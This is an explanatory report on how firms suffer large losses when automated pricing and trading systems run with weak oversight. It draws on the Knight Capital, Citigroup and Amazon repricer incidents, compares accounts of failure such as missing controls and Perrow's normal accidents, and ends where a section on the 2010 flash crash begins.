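# How firms fail when automated systems make decisions with weak oversight

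## Automated decisions, oversight and what makes a firm fragile

An automated decision system is software that carries out decisions, such as orders, price changes or payments, without a person approving each one. Shops use these systems to price goods and reorder stock, banks and investment funds use them to trade, and many companies use them for parts of their daily operations. Firms adopt them to save time and money. Some firms have lost large sums, or collapsed, because a program made a series of bad decisions and nobody noticed or stopped it in time.

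The repricer, a tool that changes a seller's prices by if-then rules, is among the simplest of these systems. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, built a working copy of the dashboard that sellers fill in. The seller picks a starting price, a rule for when its own offer holds the "Buy Box" (the slot in which a marketplace shows only the cheapest offer), and another for when a rival holds it. A typical rule is to go one unit below the rival. The seller also chooses what happens if the result falls outside the allowed price range. The program then applies the rules without the seller approving any of the price changes. Such tools are common. The European Commission reported in 2017 that most online firms tracked competitors' prices and that two-thirds of those used pricing software (cited in Hillenbrand and colleagues).

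Software that only recommends a price differs from software that sets one, but the difference is a matter of degree. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) represents it as the probability, p, that a person accepts the software's price instead of choosing another. At p = 0 the person decides everything, and at p = 1 the firm has fully delegated the decision. A manager who clicks "approve" on every suggestion is therefore also at p = 1.

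An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan and carry out several steps with tools such as databases, email or payments. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement. A person may review and approve every action, approve only significant steps, approve only critical steps such as payments above a fixed amount, or only observe. Once an agent can make payments without a person approving each one, it is also an automated decision system. Unlike a repricer, which follows rules the seller wrote, the agent works out some of its own steps.

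### One pricing program, from data to feedback

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, prices around 600,000 products at any one time. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes the program that sets Zalando's discounts during sales campaigns such as Black Friday.

For each article, the program first takes the last ten days of sales, stock levels and page views, along with the brand, the undiscounted price and the calendar. A demand model then forecasts how many units will sell on each day of the campaign at each possible discount. The engineers designed the model so that a deeper discount can never lower the forecast.

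Next, an optimizer turns forecasts into prices. It caps expected sales at the stock in the warehouse, subtracts expected returns and costs, and picks for each article the discount d that maximizes

LTP(d) + α · NMV(d)

where NMV (net merchandise value) is revenue from the campaign after returns and tax, and LTP is long-term profit, which includes what the unsold stock could earn later. The weight α expresses how much future profit the managers will give up for revenue now. The chosen discount goes onto the shop's page, customers buy or don't, and their purchases enter the next ten-day window of data. That last step is the feedback, and through it an error in today's price can affect tomorrow's forecast.

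The program cut the time Zalando needed for a pricing decision from hours to minutes, and across 23 trials in twelve countries it earned about 6% more profit than the older, partly manual method. Birr and colleagues call it a decision-support tool rather than full automation, because managers compare several complete sets of discounts, calculated with different values of α, and choose among them. But each set covers a whole assortment, so although managers choose α, most of the individual prices reach the shop without anyone approving them one by one. This report counts those prices as automated decisions.

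### Where oversight acts

Oversight has four parts: limits set before action, monitoring during it, authority to stop it, and review afterwards.

A pricing program applies its limits after the optimizer chooses a price and before that price reaches the shop's page. A hard limit is a threshold at which software blocks further action without asking anyone. A soft warning is an alert that a person can ignore or override. One hard limit is the minimum price that Amazon's *Automate pricing* requires sellers to set before repricing starts, though the maximum is optional. *Interpretable Price Bounds Estimation with Shape Constraints in Price Optimization* (Ikeda et al., 2024) gives a practical reason for such bounds. The staff who run pricing still have to answer for the price, and they find it hard to trust a system that suggests prices far from those they set before.

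A limit helps only if it covers the right quantity at the right level. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading arm meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. The order system raised 711 alerts, of which 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), in which the British bank supervisor fined the firm £33.9 million. The pop-up window showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could override the soft blocks without scrolling through the rest. London had no hard limit on the total value of a basket, although Citi's New York desk did. London did have a hard limit on each individual share, but it was set at $2 billion, which the firm later cut to $250 million. The trading software sold shares worth $1.4 billion before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the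 order, about 15 minutes after entering it.

Monitoring takes place after the price is set and before the feedback arrives. A retailer can monitor by comparing incoming sales with the forecast while there is still time to act. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), is stricter for firms that trade by algorithm in the UK. It requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor the activity in real time. Citi had two teams watching for problems that day, but neither alerted the trader.

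Noticing that an automated system has gone wrong is separate from having the authority to stop it. The same trading rules require "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all unexecuted orders at once. The equivalent in a shop is someone who has the power to freeze prices or restore yesterday's, and who can be reached outside working hours. Zalando's engineers allowed managers to intervene manually in unforeseen circumstances, and give the COVID-19 pandemic as an example.

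The last kind of oversight is review. Trading firms in the UK must validate their algorithms every year and fix the faults they find. Zalando ran trials with a similar purpose before its program took over most campaign pricing. The program had to pass a "do no harm" test by performing at least as well as the existing method. A reviewer who checks only forecast accuracy can miss large differences in how far models overestimate profit. In a simulation, Birr and colleagues compared two demand models of almost equal accuracy. With one, the expected profit contribution was 15% above what a perfect forecast would have produced, but the actual contribution was 7% below it. With the other, the expected contribution was about 6% below that benchmark and the actual contribution about 8% below.

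### What an error costs

One bad decision is a single wrong price, order or payment. A run of bad decisions is the same error carried out again and again until something ends it. For a run, the basic accounting is

loss = harm per action × actions per hour × hours until stopped.

The last term, "time to stop", is the time from the first wrong action to the last. It consists of the time it takes to notice the problem and the time it then takes to halt it.

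In a hypothetical example, a retailer's program underprices every order by $15. At 2,000 orders an hour, the error costs $30,000 an hour. If it begins at nine on Friday evening and staff don't find and stop it until nine on Monday morning, it runs for 60 hours and costs $1.8 million. If a hard limit halts the program after ten minutes, the same error costs $5,000.

The median small business in the United States held enough cash in 2025 to cover 17.6 days of its usual spending, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Small business snapshot* (2026). The latest dollar figures are from 2015, when JPMorgan Chase put the median cash balance at $12,100 and outflows at $374 a day. The ten-minute loss would take about two-fifths of that balance, or 13 days of spending. The 60-hour loss is nearly 150 times the balance. A business of that size does not handle 2,000 orders an hour, so these comparisons give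 only a rough sense of scale.

Whether a firm survives depends on how large the loss is relative to its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. A retailer with $100 million of capital loses 1.8% of it over that weekend, while one with $2 million loses 90%. The second is a fragile firm, meaning one in which a small error in an automated decision can cause a loss that is large relative to its capital before anyone stops it. The definition does not depend on the quality of the software, so two firms can run the same faulty program and only one be fragile, because it has less capital or takes longer to stop the error.

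On Friday 12 December 2014, an error in the repricing tool RepricerExpress cut the prices of goods on Amazon's British site to as little as a penny. The error lasted from 7 to 8 p.m., according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company* reports that it affected more than 2,000 sellers and up to 75 million items. In Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014), one seller complained of losing $15,000 of stock within 40 minutes, which is more than the median American small business held in cash in 2015.

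The arithmetic leaves out two features of this case. Bargain hunters rush to buy at a price of one penny, so the number of actions per hour rises while the error lasts. But some of the harm was reversible. Amazon could cancel some orders but not those it had already dispatched, so the final loss depended partly on how fast the warehouse shipped them.

A single decision can also be ruinous if it is large enough, as Citi's basket shows, and then even a quick stop may come too late. Firms need a cap on size to prevent such a decision and a cap on repetition to stop a run of repeated ones. The UK trading rules require both a maximum value for any order and a throttle that disables a strategy after a fixed number of repeated executions until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

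### How errors spread

Errors spread in three ways. The formula describes one of them, repetition inside a single system. This is the easiest to stop because it takes only one switch in one place.

An error can also pass from one department's system to another's. Suppose the invented retailer's stock-ordering program treats the weekend's sales as real demand and orders 100,000 more units. Correcting the price on Monday doesn't cancel the order, so the retailer keeps losing money on the excess stock. Such links between systems are a normal part of their design. Zalando's campaign program takes its estimate of what unsold stock will earn from a separate weekly pricing system, so a mistake in the weekly figures would shift campaign discounts even if the campaign program itself worked correctly. More generally, decisions that look plausible locally can become unreliable at the level of the whole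 system, as Shen, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*. Testing each program alone will not find such faults. Citi had tested its systems one at a time but never followed an order through all of them, and the Prudential Regulation Authority judged that doing so could have exposed the gaps in Citi's controls.

Finally, errors pass between firms. A rival's repricer with an undercutting rule will follow a mistaken price downwards, and a supplier's planning software will treat an inflated order as a sign of demand. Firms that use the same tool can also make the same mistake, as the 2,000 sellers did, even when no error passes between them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect more of this if many firms run copies of the same agent, since similar mistakes do not cancel out. A manager can halt the firm's own program but has no power over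 another firm's.

### Four explanations and the questions that divide them

Why do some firms fail to stop such errors in time? There are four main answers.

- Controls were missing: the firm lacked an ordinary safeguard, such as a hard limit or a tested stop switch, that people in its trade already knew how to build. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, is the leading example.
- Complexity and speed make some failures unavoidable: parts that each work as designed combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the steps follow one another too fast for anyone to intervene. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such failures normal accidents.
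- Managers caused the loss: they chose the targets, the pace of growth or the overrides that turned a model's errors into large bets. Zillow, an American property company that used a model to price the houses it bought, is the leading example.
- Checking costs more than acting: software has made a decision almost free, while finding out whether it was right still takes skilled and paid time. Firms therefore choose to check too little, sometimes knowingly.

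All four explanations can apply to the same loss, so it is useful to ask how much each explains in a given case. They rest on different factual assumptions. If human reviewers reliably catch errors, a missing reviewer is a missing control, and firms know how to fix it. But if reviewers approve most decisions without properly checking them, adding one changes little, and the cost of proper checking becomes the obstacle.

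Two questions matter most to the complexity view. The first is whether errors grow as they pass along a chain of automated firms, which matters because no single firm can observe the whole chain. The second is whether a firm's own limits protect it when other firms' algorithms are all selling at once. If those limits do protect it, the case for better controls is much stronger.

The last dispute is about AI agents. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, which fits the view that firms fail because of the cost of checking. Those who blame missing controls can reply that an agent, like any other program, needs a spending cap and an off switch. The dispute then depends largely on whether agents need more or less supervision as they become more capable.

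## The view that missing controls cause the losses: Knight Capital

Regulators who investigate a runaway trading loss usually list the safeguards the firm lacked. The first explanation is that the loss happened because those safeguards were missing. On this view, software will always contain mistakes, but a firm that caps its positions, checks its releases and can switch a program off should lose only a small amount when one occurs.

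The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, described Knight Capital's failure step by step in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### How the fault reached the market

Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and sent them to exchanges as smaller "child" orders. The router contained an old function called Power Peg. While Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete.

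Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where a signal could still start it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, because another application needed it, and did not retest Power Peg. From then on the counter could not stop Power Peg, but this did no harm as long as nothing started the function.

The New York Stock Exchange was preparing to start a program for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. This was safe only if Knight had removed the old code from every server. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a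 check.

The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened. An internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router never received that information. The 212 parent orders produced 4 million trades, nearly 19,000 per order and about 1,500 a second.

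Senior staff saw at the opening that something was wrong. A large position was building up in the 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. But the monitoring screen, PMON, showed positions without their limits, so viewers had to know the limits by heart. PMON also gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them.

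The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural first step when a system misbehaves after a release. The flag then activated Power Peg on all eight servers instead of one, so more parent orders triggered the fault.

Knight noticed the problem quickly but was slow to stop it, and after 45 minutes it had traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It held $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million and left the firm with what the SEC called significant net capital problems. Knight's parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO, the following July.

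### How soon a limit would have acted

The two positions add up to $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes. Knight had already set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account, which the positions would have passed in less than a second at that rate. But Knight had not connected the limit to its order entry system, so exceeding it did not block orders or alert anyone.

The loss came to about 7% of the positions. If that proportion held for smaller positions, different limits would have given roughly these results:

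| Limit on total positions | Time to reach it | Loss at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $20 million | 8 seconds | $1.4 million |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | $14 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $70 million |

The real pace was probably uneven, since the attempted repair made the problem worse partway through. The 7% is probably too high for a small position, because Knight's own orders were moving prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. A limit would also have needed a faster source of data than PMON. Still, the conclusion does not depend on the exact figures. The $2 million limit may have been too low for an automatic stop on a busy day, but a $200 million limit would still have prevented about 97% of the loss.

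Knight had some automatic controls. The systems that handled orders before they reached the router checked them for errors, and a price limit stopped the router from trading more than 9.5% away from the best quoted price. The limit did not apply to these 212 orders, because they were received before the opening and meant for the opening auction. The fault arose inside the router, after the error checks, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

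### The market access rule and Knight's reviews

American law already required a limit of this kind. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, after some brokers had let customers send orders straight to an exchange with no checks. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that stop an order from reaching the market if it would take the broker or a customer past a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The controls must also block orders that look wrong in price or size or seem to be duplicates. With few exceptions, the broker must run these controls itself. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

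The SEC explained the need for the rule with an invented example in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). A faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm takes two minutes to notice, it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The value of these orders grows more than twice as fast as Knight's positions did 21 months later. The SEC gave brokers until 30 November 2011 to comply with the part on capital thresholds, so this part had applied to Knight for eight months when the accident happened.

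Knight reviewed its controls against the rule and passed them. According to the SEC, the compliance department listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. A review of that kind cannot reveal that a control is missing. The reviewers did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or whether PMON could stop an order. Staff disagreed about whether some of the written review procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC treated this as an honest drafting error. The chief executive and the eight senior employees who had signed similar statements all believed that the firm met the rule.

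Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems. On Monday morning, one of its market-making desks was still producing price quotes from the test data. Knight then restricted the desk's system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. Each step made sense for that system, and the stop after a trade was a small hard limit. But Knight did not ask whether its other systems could also send out a stream of mistaken orders, and its written description of its controls did not include the desk until July 2012.

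The case was the SEC's first under the rule and ended in a $12 million penalty. One of the agency's enforcement chiefs said in the announcement that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm (SEC, 2013). Brokers can ask this without predicting the particular malfunction. Knight needed only to suppose that its router might one day send too many orders, not that a reused flag would trigger nine-year-old code on one forgotten server.

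### Accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has turned this view into a general theory. Accident investigators traditionally looked for a part that broke or a person who made a mistake. Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that this works badly for software, because software involved in an accident has usually done exactly what its programmers intended.

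One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all its settings unchanged. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. Catalyst had just entered the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the flow low, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component had worked to specification, but the plant lacked a constraint, a rule that the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

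In Leveson's model, an accident happens when nothing enforces such a constraint. She takes from the cybernetics writer Ross Ashby four things that any controller, human or automatic, needs: a goal, a means of acting on the process, a model of how the process behaves, and a way of observing its current state. Knight had a goal, since it had a figure for the largest position it wanted in the 33 Account, but it fell short on the other three. PMON could not act on the router, the technology team had the wrong model of the fault when it removed the new code, and the screen showed information late and did not show the limits.

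Leveson's idea of a control is wider than the SEC's and includes training, reporting lines, budgets and government inspections as well as automatic blocks. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, separates three levels of cause: the events themselves, the conditions that directly produced them, and the systemic reasons those conditions existed, such as production pressure or a failure to learn from earlier incidents. Fixing the systemic reasons prevents many different accidents, but Knight's response to the October 2011 loss stayed close to the first level, where a fix prevents only a repeat of the same accident. The model's breadth also makes it weaker as evidence, because after almost any loss somebody can name a constraint that would have prevented it.

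Research on organizations that rarely fail also supports this view. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examines flight operations on American aircraft carriers. It was a response to earlier studies, which had concluded that most organizations doing complex, hazardous work under severe time pressure would eventually fail spectacularly. Rochlin and colleagues observe that no one on or off a carrier can know every task needed to fly its aircraft safely, yet carriers have a remarkable safety record. Later researchers linked records like this to technical expertise, stable procedures, a high priority on safety and close attention to small problems. If carriers can operate safely, complexity and speed alone need not make a trading firm fail. Knight's 97 unread emails suggest that it did not pay close attention to small problems.

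The evidence from the carriers does not support every item on the SEC's list, however. The SEC repeatedly faulted Knight for its lack of written procedures, but the carrier crews wrote down little of their work. Rochlin and colleagues had expected a ship run by the book and were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked under the formal hierarchy. Reliable organizations can also carry leftovers like Power Peg. *Organizing for Reliability* retells an army story about a gun drill with a step that nobody could explain until a veteran of the First World War recognized it as holding the horses. The book also points out that the original studies looked at parts of larger organizations. A flight deck's record is weak evidence about the rest of the navy, and weaker still about a brokerage.

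### What stopped Citigroup's mistaken order

Citigroup's London trading arm had many more automatic controls than Knight's router, and the mistaken basket order of May 2022 encountered them one after another. The FCA traced the order through each stage. It fined the firm £27.8 million, in addition to the Prudential Regulation Authority's penalty.

The trader had typed 58 million, the intended dollar amount, into the box for the number of index units. Each unit was worth $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally showed the order's value, but its price feed was down that morning and the software had filled in a price of minus one. The field therefore read −58,000,000, which looked like the figure the trader expected.

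| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks at entry stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system refused, for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No check suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls held back about 94% of the basket by value. The hard blocks at entry applied to any order in a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares, and they stopped 58 orders. The other 291 orders triggered at most soft warnings, and the trader sent all of them on. This is close to a natural experiment, since the basket, trader and minute were the same for both groups, although the orders that triggered a hard block were also the largest.

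The order triggered a soft warning about its total value, because London had a soft limit of $100 million per basket. But without the price feed the software could not calculate the total, so the warning showed only that the value could not be found, and it appeared at the bottom of the list of 711. After the trader overrode the list, another window showed the correct value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may have played a part, since a field on the screen had already seemed to confirm the order.

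The firm lost $48 million, and would have lost more if the trading algorithm had not been designed to spread the sales over the whole day. One check suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. The check suspended only eight of the orders, and a better-tuned limit would have reduced the loss.

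The FCA judged that a hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. New York had had such a limit since 2013, nine years before the accident, and London installed its own, set at $4 billion, 11 days after it. This suggests that London could have installed one sooner. The level of the limit also matters, because a $4 billion cap stops a $444 billion mistake but allows a $3 billion one, which would be about 50 times what this trader intended.

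### Explanation or hindsight?

John Allspaw, an engineer who writes about failures in web operations, rejects the SEC's order as an account of what happened at Knight. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), he argues that a regulator's job is to compare a firm's conduct with the rules, and that this does not explain why people acted as they did. Statements that staff "should have" or "could have" done something describe events that never took place, and leave out what the engineers knew that morning, what competing goals they had, and why their choices seemed sensible to them. Aviation has an investigator independent of the regulator that enforces the rules, but electronic trading in the United States had none.

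Allspaw also warns that departures from procedure are common in work that ends safely. If so, finding that some preceded an accident proves little. He asks whether Knight would seem equally careless if the same events had cost it $1,000.

Leveson shares much of this criticism. In 1995 an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer to select a beacon called Rozo, and the computer selected a different one. Leveson lists seven explanations, from pilot error to faulty charts to the lack of an international standard, each of which fully accounts for how the keystroke led to the wrong turn. Which one becomes "the cause" depends on where the investigator stops, and an investigator looking for someone to blame tends to stop early. *Choosing remedies after accidents*, by Morris, Moore and Sim, reports experiments that support this. After completing an "if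 only" thought about an accident, many participants chose remedies aimed at human error, even in a setting where such remedies were otherwise unpopular.

The objection is strong against some items on the SEC's list and weak against others. A second technician could have spotted the missing server, a retest in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter, and a closer look at the emails could have led to the old code. Each of these controls would have stopped this particular chain of events. But their importance became clear only after people knew how the accident had happened, and a firm has hundreds of similar gaps that never lead to anything.

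A hard limit on positions is different because it works whatever the cause. The case for one doesn't depend on hindsight. The SEC had described the danger in 2010 and made the remedy compulsory. Knight also knew how to build such a limit, since one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they reached a limit on profit and loss.

Citigroup received even more explicit warnings. In August 2020, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the firm's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks in the order system that later accepted the basket, and that mistaken orders might go through and disrupt the market. That month the regulator also wrote to trading firms, including Citigroup, about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades. In November 2020 auditors tested 31 controls on the desk's business,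 only three of them automatic, and judged 61% of the 31 effective.

Some evidence suggests that analysts can find missing controls without hindsight. Leveson describes a comparison at a fertilizer plant that had suffered a costly hydrogen fire. Before the plant opened, a large team had examined the design using the industry's standard method and made 436 recommendations, but had not identified a missing valve cutoff that contributed to the fire. A team less than half the size later identified the causes using a method based on Leveson's model, working only from the original design information and without knowing about the fire. However, this is only one plant, and because the standard method had already missed the accident there, the comparison could not have favored it.

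Even for the position limit, the SEC's evidence is incomplete because its order covers only one firm. To measure how much a missing limit contributes to ruin, we would need to know how many other brokers in 2012 had also failed to link their limits to order entry and came to no harm. If most had, the missing limit explains why Knight's error was so expensive, but not why the error happened at Knight rather than at another broker.

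The list also does not explain why the limit was missing. Part of the reason, according to the order, is that the reviewers checked the controls they already had. Why they did so is less clear. The SEC approved the New York exchange's program on 3 July 2012, four weeks before it opened, but the order contains no discussion of whether the deadline affected how Knight tested its code. It also contains little about how staff weighed disconnecting the router, which would have interrupted customers' orders on the new program's first morning. Allspaw (2019) compared Knight with the New York Stock Exchange's trading halt of 2015, treating both as problems of deciding what to sacrifice. The SEC's remedy, clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, would have made that decision easier by making it in advance.

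Controls are themselves software and can also fail. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft that flew with two versions of its control software as a precaution. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions. At Citigroup, technicians switched off a check in one trading system in January 2021 because another system already performed it. A bug meant that this also disabled the duplicate-order control and the checks on volume and price. In May, a year before the basket order, the system began sending orders for a single stock at about 600 a second, and it had generated 1,066,493 of them by the time staff cancelled the parent order. At that rate, the run lasted about half an hour. The exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup's monitoring teams did not, because their alerts came from the control that the bug had disabled.

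## The view that complexity and speed make some failures unavoidable

On the second explanation, even a firm with good controls will have an accident from time to time.

### Two sellers and a $23 million book

In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, and found two new copies. The cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the prices change for the next week and worked out the cause (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011).

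Both sellers were using pricing software. Once a day the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

and they rose by about 27% a day. Starting from the price that the researcher saw, the two rules give these figures:

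| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| 1 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| 2 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |
| 3 | $3,530,662 | $4,486,020 |

Eisen recorded bordeebook's price after the second round as $3,536,675.57, within two dollars of the calculated figure. Eight more rounds lead to the peak of $23.7 million, reached on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97.

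If one seller multiplies by a and the other by b, the price after n rounds is the starting price times (ab)ⁿ. The price grows without end if ab is above 1 and shrinks towards zero if ab is below 1. Under these two rules, a price of $134.97 would take about 51 days to reach the peak. Supply-chain researchers call a similar growth in orders, from shop to factory, the bullwhip effect.

Neither rule was faulty alone. Undercutting a rival by 0.17% is ordinary practice. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy a copy elsewhere if a customer ordered one, so it needed a margin. If its rival's price had been steady, bordeebook's price would have stayed 27% higher. If bordeebook had added 0.1% instead, the product of the two multipliers would have been 0.9993, and both prices would have drifted slowly down.

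However, the example is poor evidence that such failures are unavoidable. Eisen points out that neither program had a built-in sanity check, and a maximum price would have stopped the spiral. The sellers also had weeks to notice, and there is no sign that either lost money. The theory that follows is about systems in which such surprises come too fast for anyone to correct.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

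The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1999), first published in 1984, he starts by observing that small failures happen all the time in designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment. Engineers expect them and provide backups. Perrow focuses on accidents in which two or more small failures interact in a way the designers had not thought of.

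Perrow calls an interaction linear if it belongs to the expected sequence of work, or if people can at least see it coming. If a crane's cable snaps above a boiler, for example, the operator knows the load will fall on it. Complex interactions are unplanned, or planned and then forgotten, and the people running the system cannot see or understand them at the time. The interaction at Knight Capital, where a reused flag switched on an old trading function, fits this description.

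Perrow gives the example of the Dauntless Colocotronis, a tanker that scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The wreck happened to cut the hull where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the warm pump room, became runnier, and leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire crew opened a door and met a series of explosions. Three small gas tanks stored behind the door had burst in the heat, but the fire crew believed the oil was producing explosive gas and retreated. No designer had meant the hull, the pump room and the gas tanks to affect one another.

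Perrow's other property is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot be delayed or reordered, only one method leads to the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Designers have to build in any buffers because people have no time to improvise them. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order of work or find a substitute.

Perrow combined the two properties in a chart, of which these are some of the entries:

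| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, mines, research firms |

Normal accidents happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Operators of these systems cannot work out what is happening before the failure spreads, and their first attempts at repair may make it worse. "Normal" means that the accident follows from the nature of the system, regardless of how often it happens. Perrow compares such accidents to death, which is normal although each person dies only once.

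The chart has no entry for electronic trading or pricing. The two booksellers would fit beside the universities and mines, since their programs interacted unexpectedly but hours passed between steps. A router that makes 1,500 trades a second would be closer to the nuclear plants. A system's position on the chart is a matter of degree, and even in the most complex systems nearly all interactions are linear.

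A system's complexity and coupling can change. Perrow thinks that better organization and technology made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. A retailer could do something similar by changing prices once a night instead of continuously, which would give staff a day to correct a mistake before the next change built on it.

Perrow also excludes many disasters from the theory. He attributes several fatal mining accidents to pressure to produce, careless management and the dangers of the work. He classes the chemical contamination at Seveso in Italy and at Love Canal in New York State as component failures, and in both cases the company already knew about the hazard. A loss is therefore not a normal accident just because the firm used complicated software.

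### Why safeguards and central control can make things worse

Perrow argues that each backup or alarm added to guard against a possible failure also creates new ways for parts to interact. He relies partly on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who studied common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several components at once. Hagen found that engineers kept responding to these failures by adding components, and that the added complexity was itself a main source of the failures.

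A safeguard was the source of a false alarm at NORAD, the American air defense command, in June 1980. A device there sent a continuous test message to the military command posts to confirm that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a warning of a real attack, with the number of missiles set to zero. A faulty 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines before officers, who could see no missiles on radar or by satellite, called off the alert. NORAD had no screen that showed what the device was sending. Princeton University Press's description of the later edition of *Normal Accidents* gives Chernobyl as another case, because tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown.

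Such cases show that safeguards can cause accidents, but not that they cause more than they prevent. The type of safeguard also matters, because a backup system has to detect a fault, take over and coordinate with the original, while a cap on order size only has to compare an order with a limit. At Citigroup, switching off a redundant check caused trouble, much as Perrow would expect, but simple thresholds blocked much of the mistaken basket.

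Perrow's argument about authority is harder to answer with better engineering. In a complex system, the people closest to the trouble need freedom to investigate and depart from the manual, because it doesn't cover the combination of faults they face. Staff in a tightly coupled system have no time for that and must carry out orders or procedures at once and without question. A system with both properties needs local discretion and central control at the same time. Perrow writes of his attempts to design such an organization that "we could not find a way to have both."

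Trading firms face the same problem. A standing order to disconnect any malfunctioning router, the kind of guidance the SEC wanted from Knight, would also apply to harmless faults, which an engineer might have recognized as harmless in a few minutes. Firms can reduce the problem by having software halt trading automatically and letting people judge when to restart it. The largest test of this arrangement took place on an exchange.

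### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

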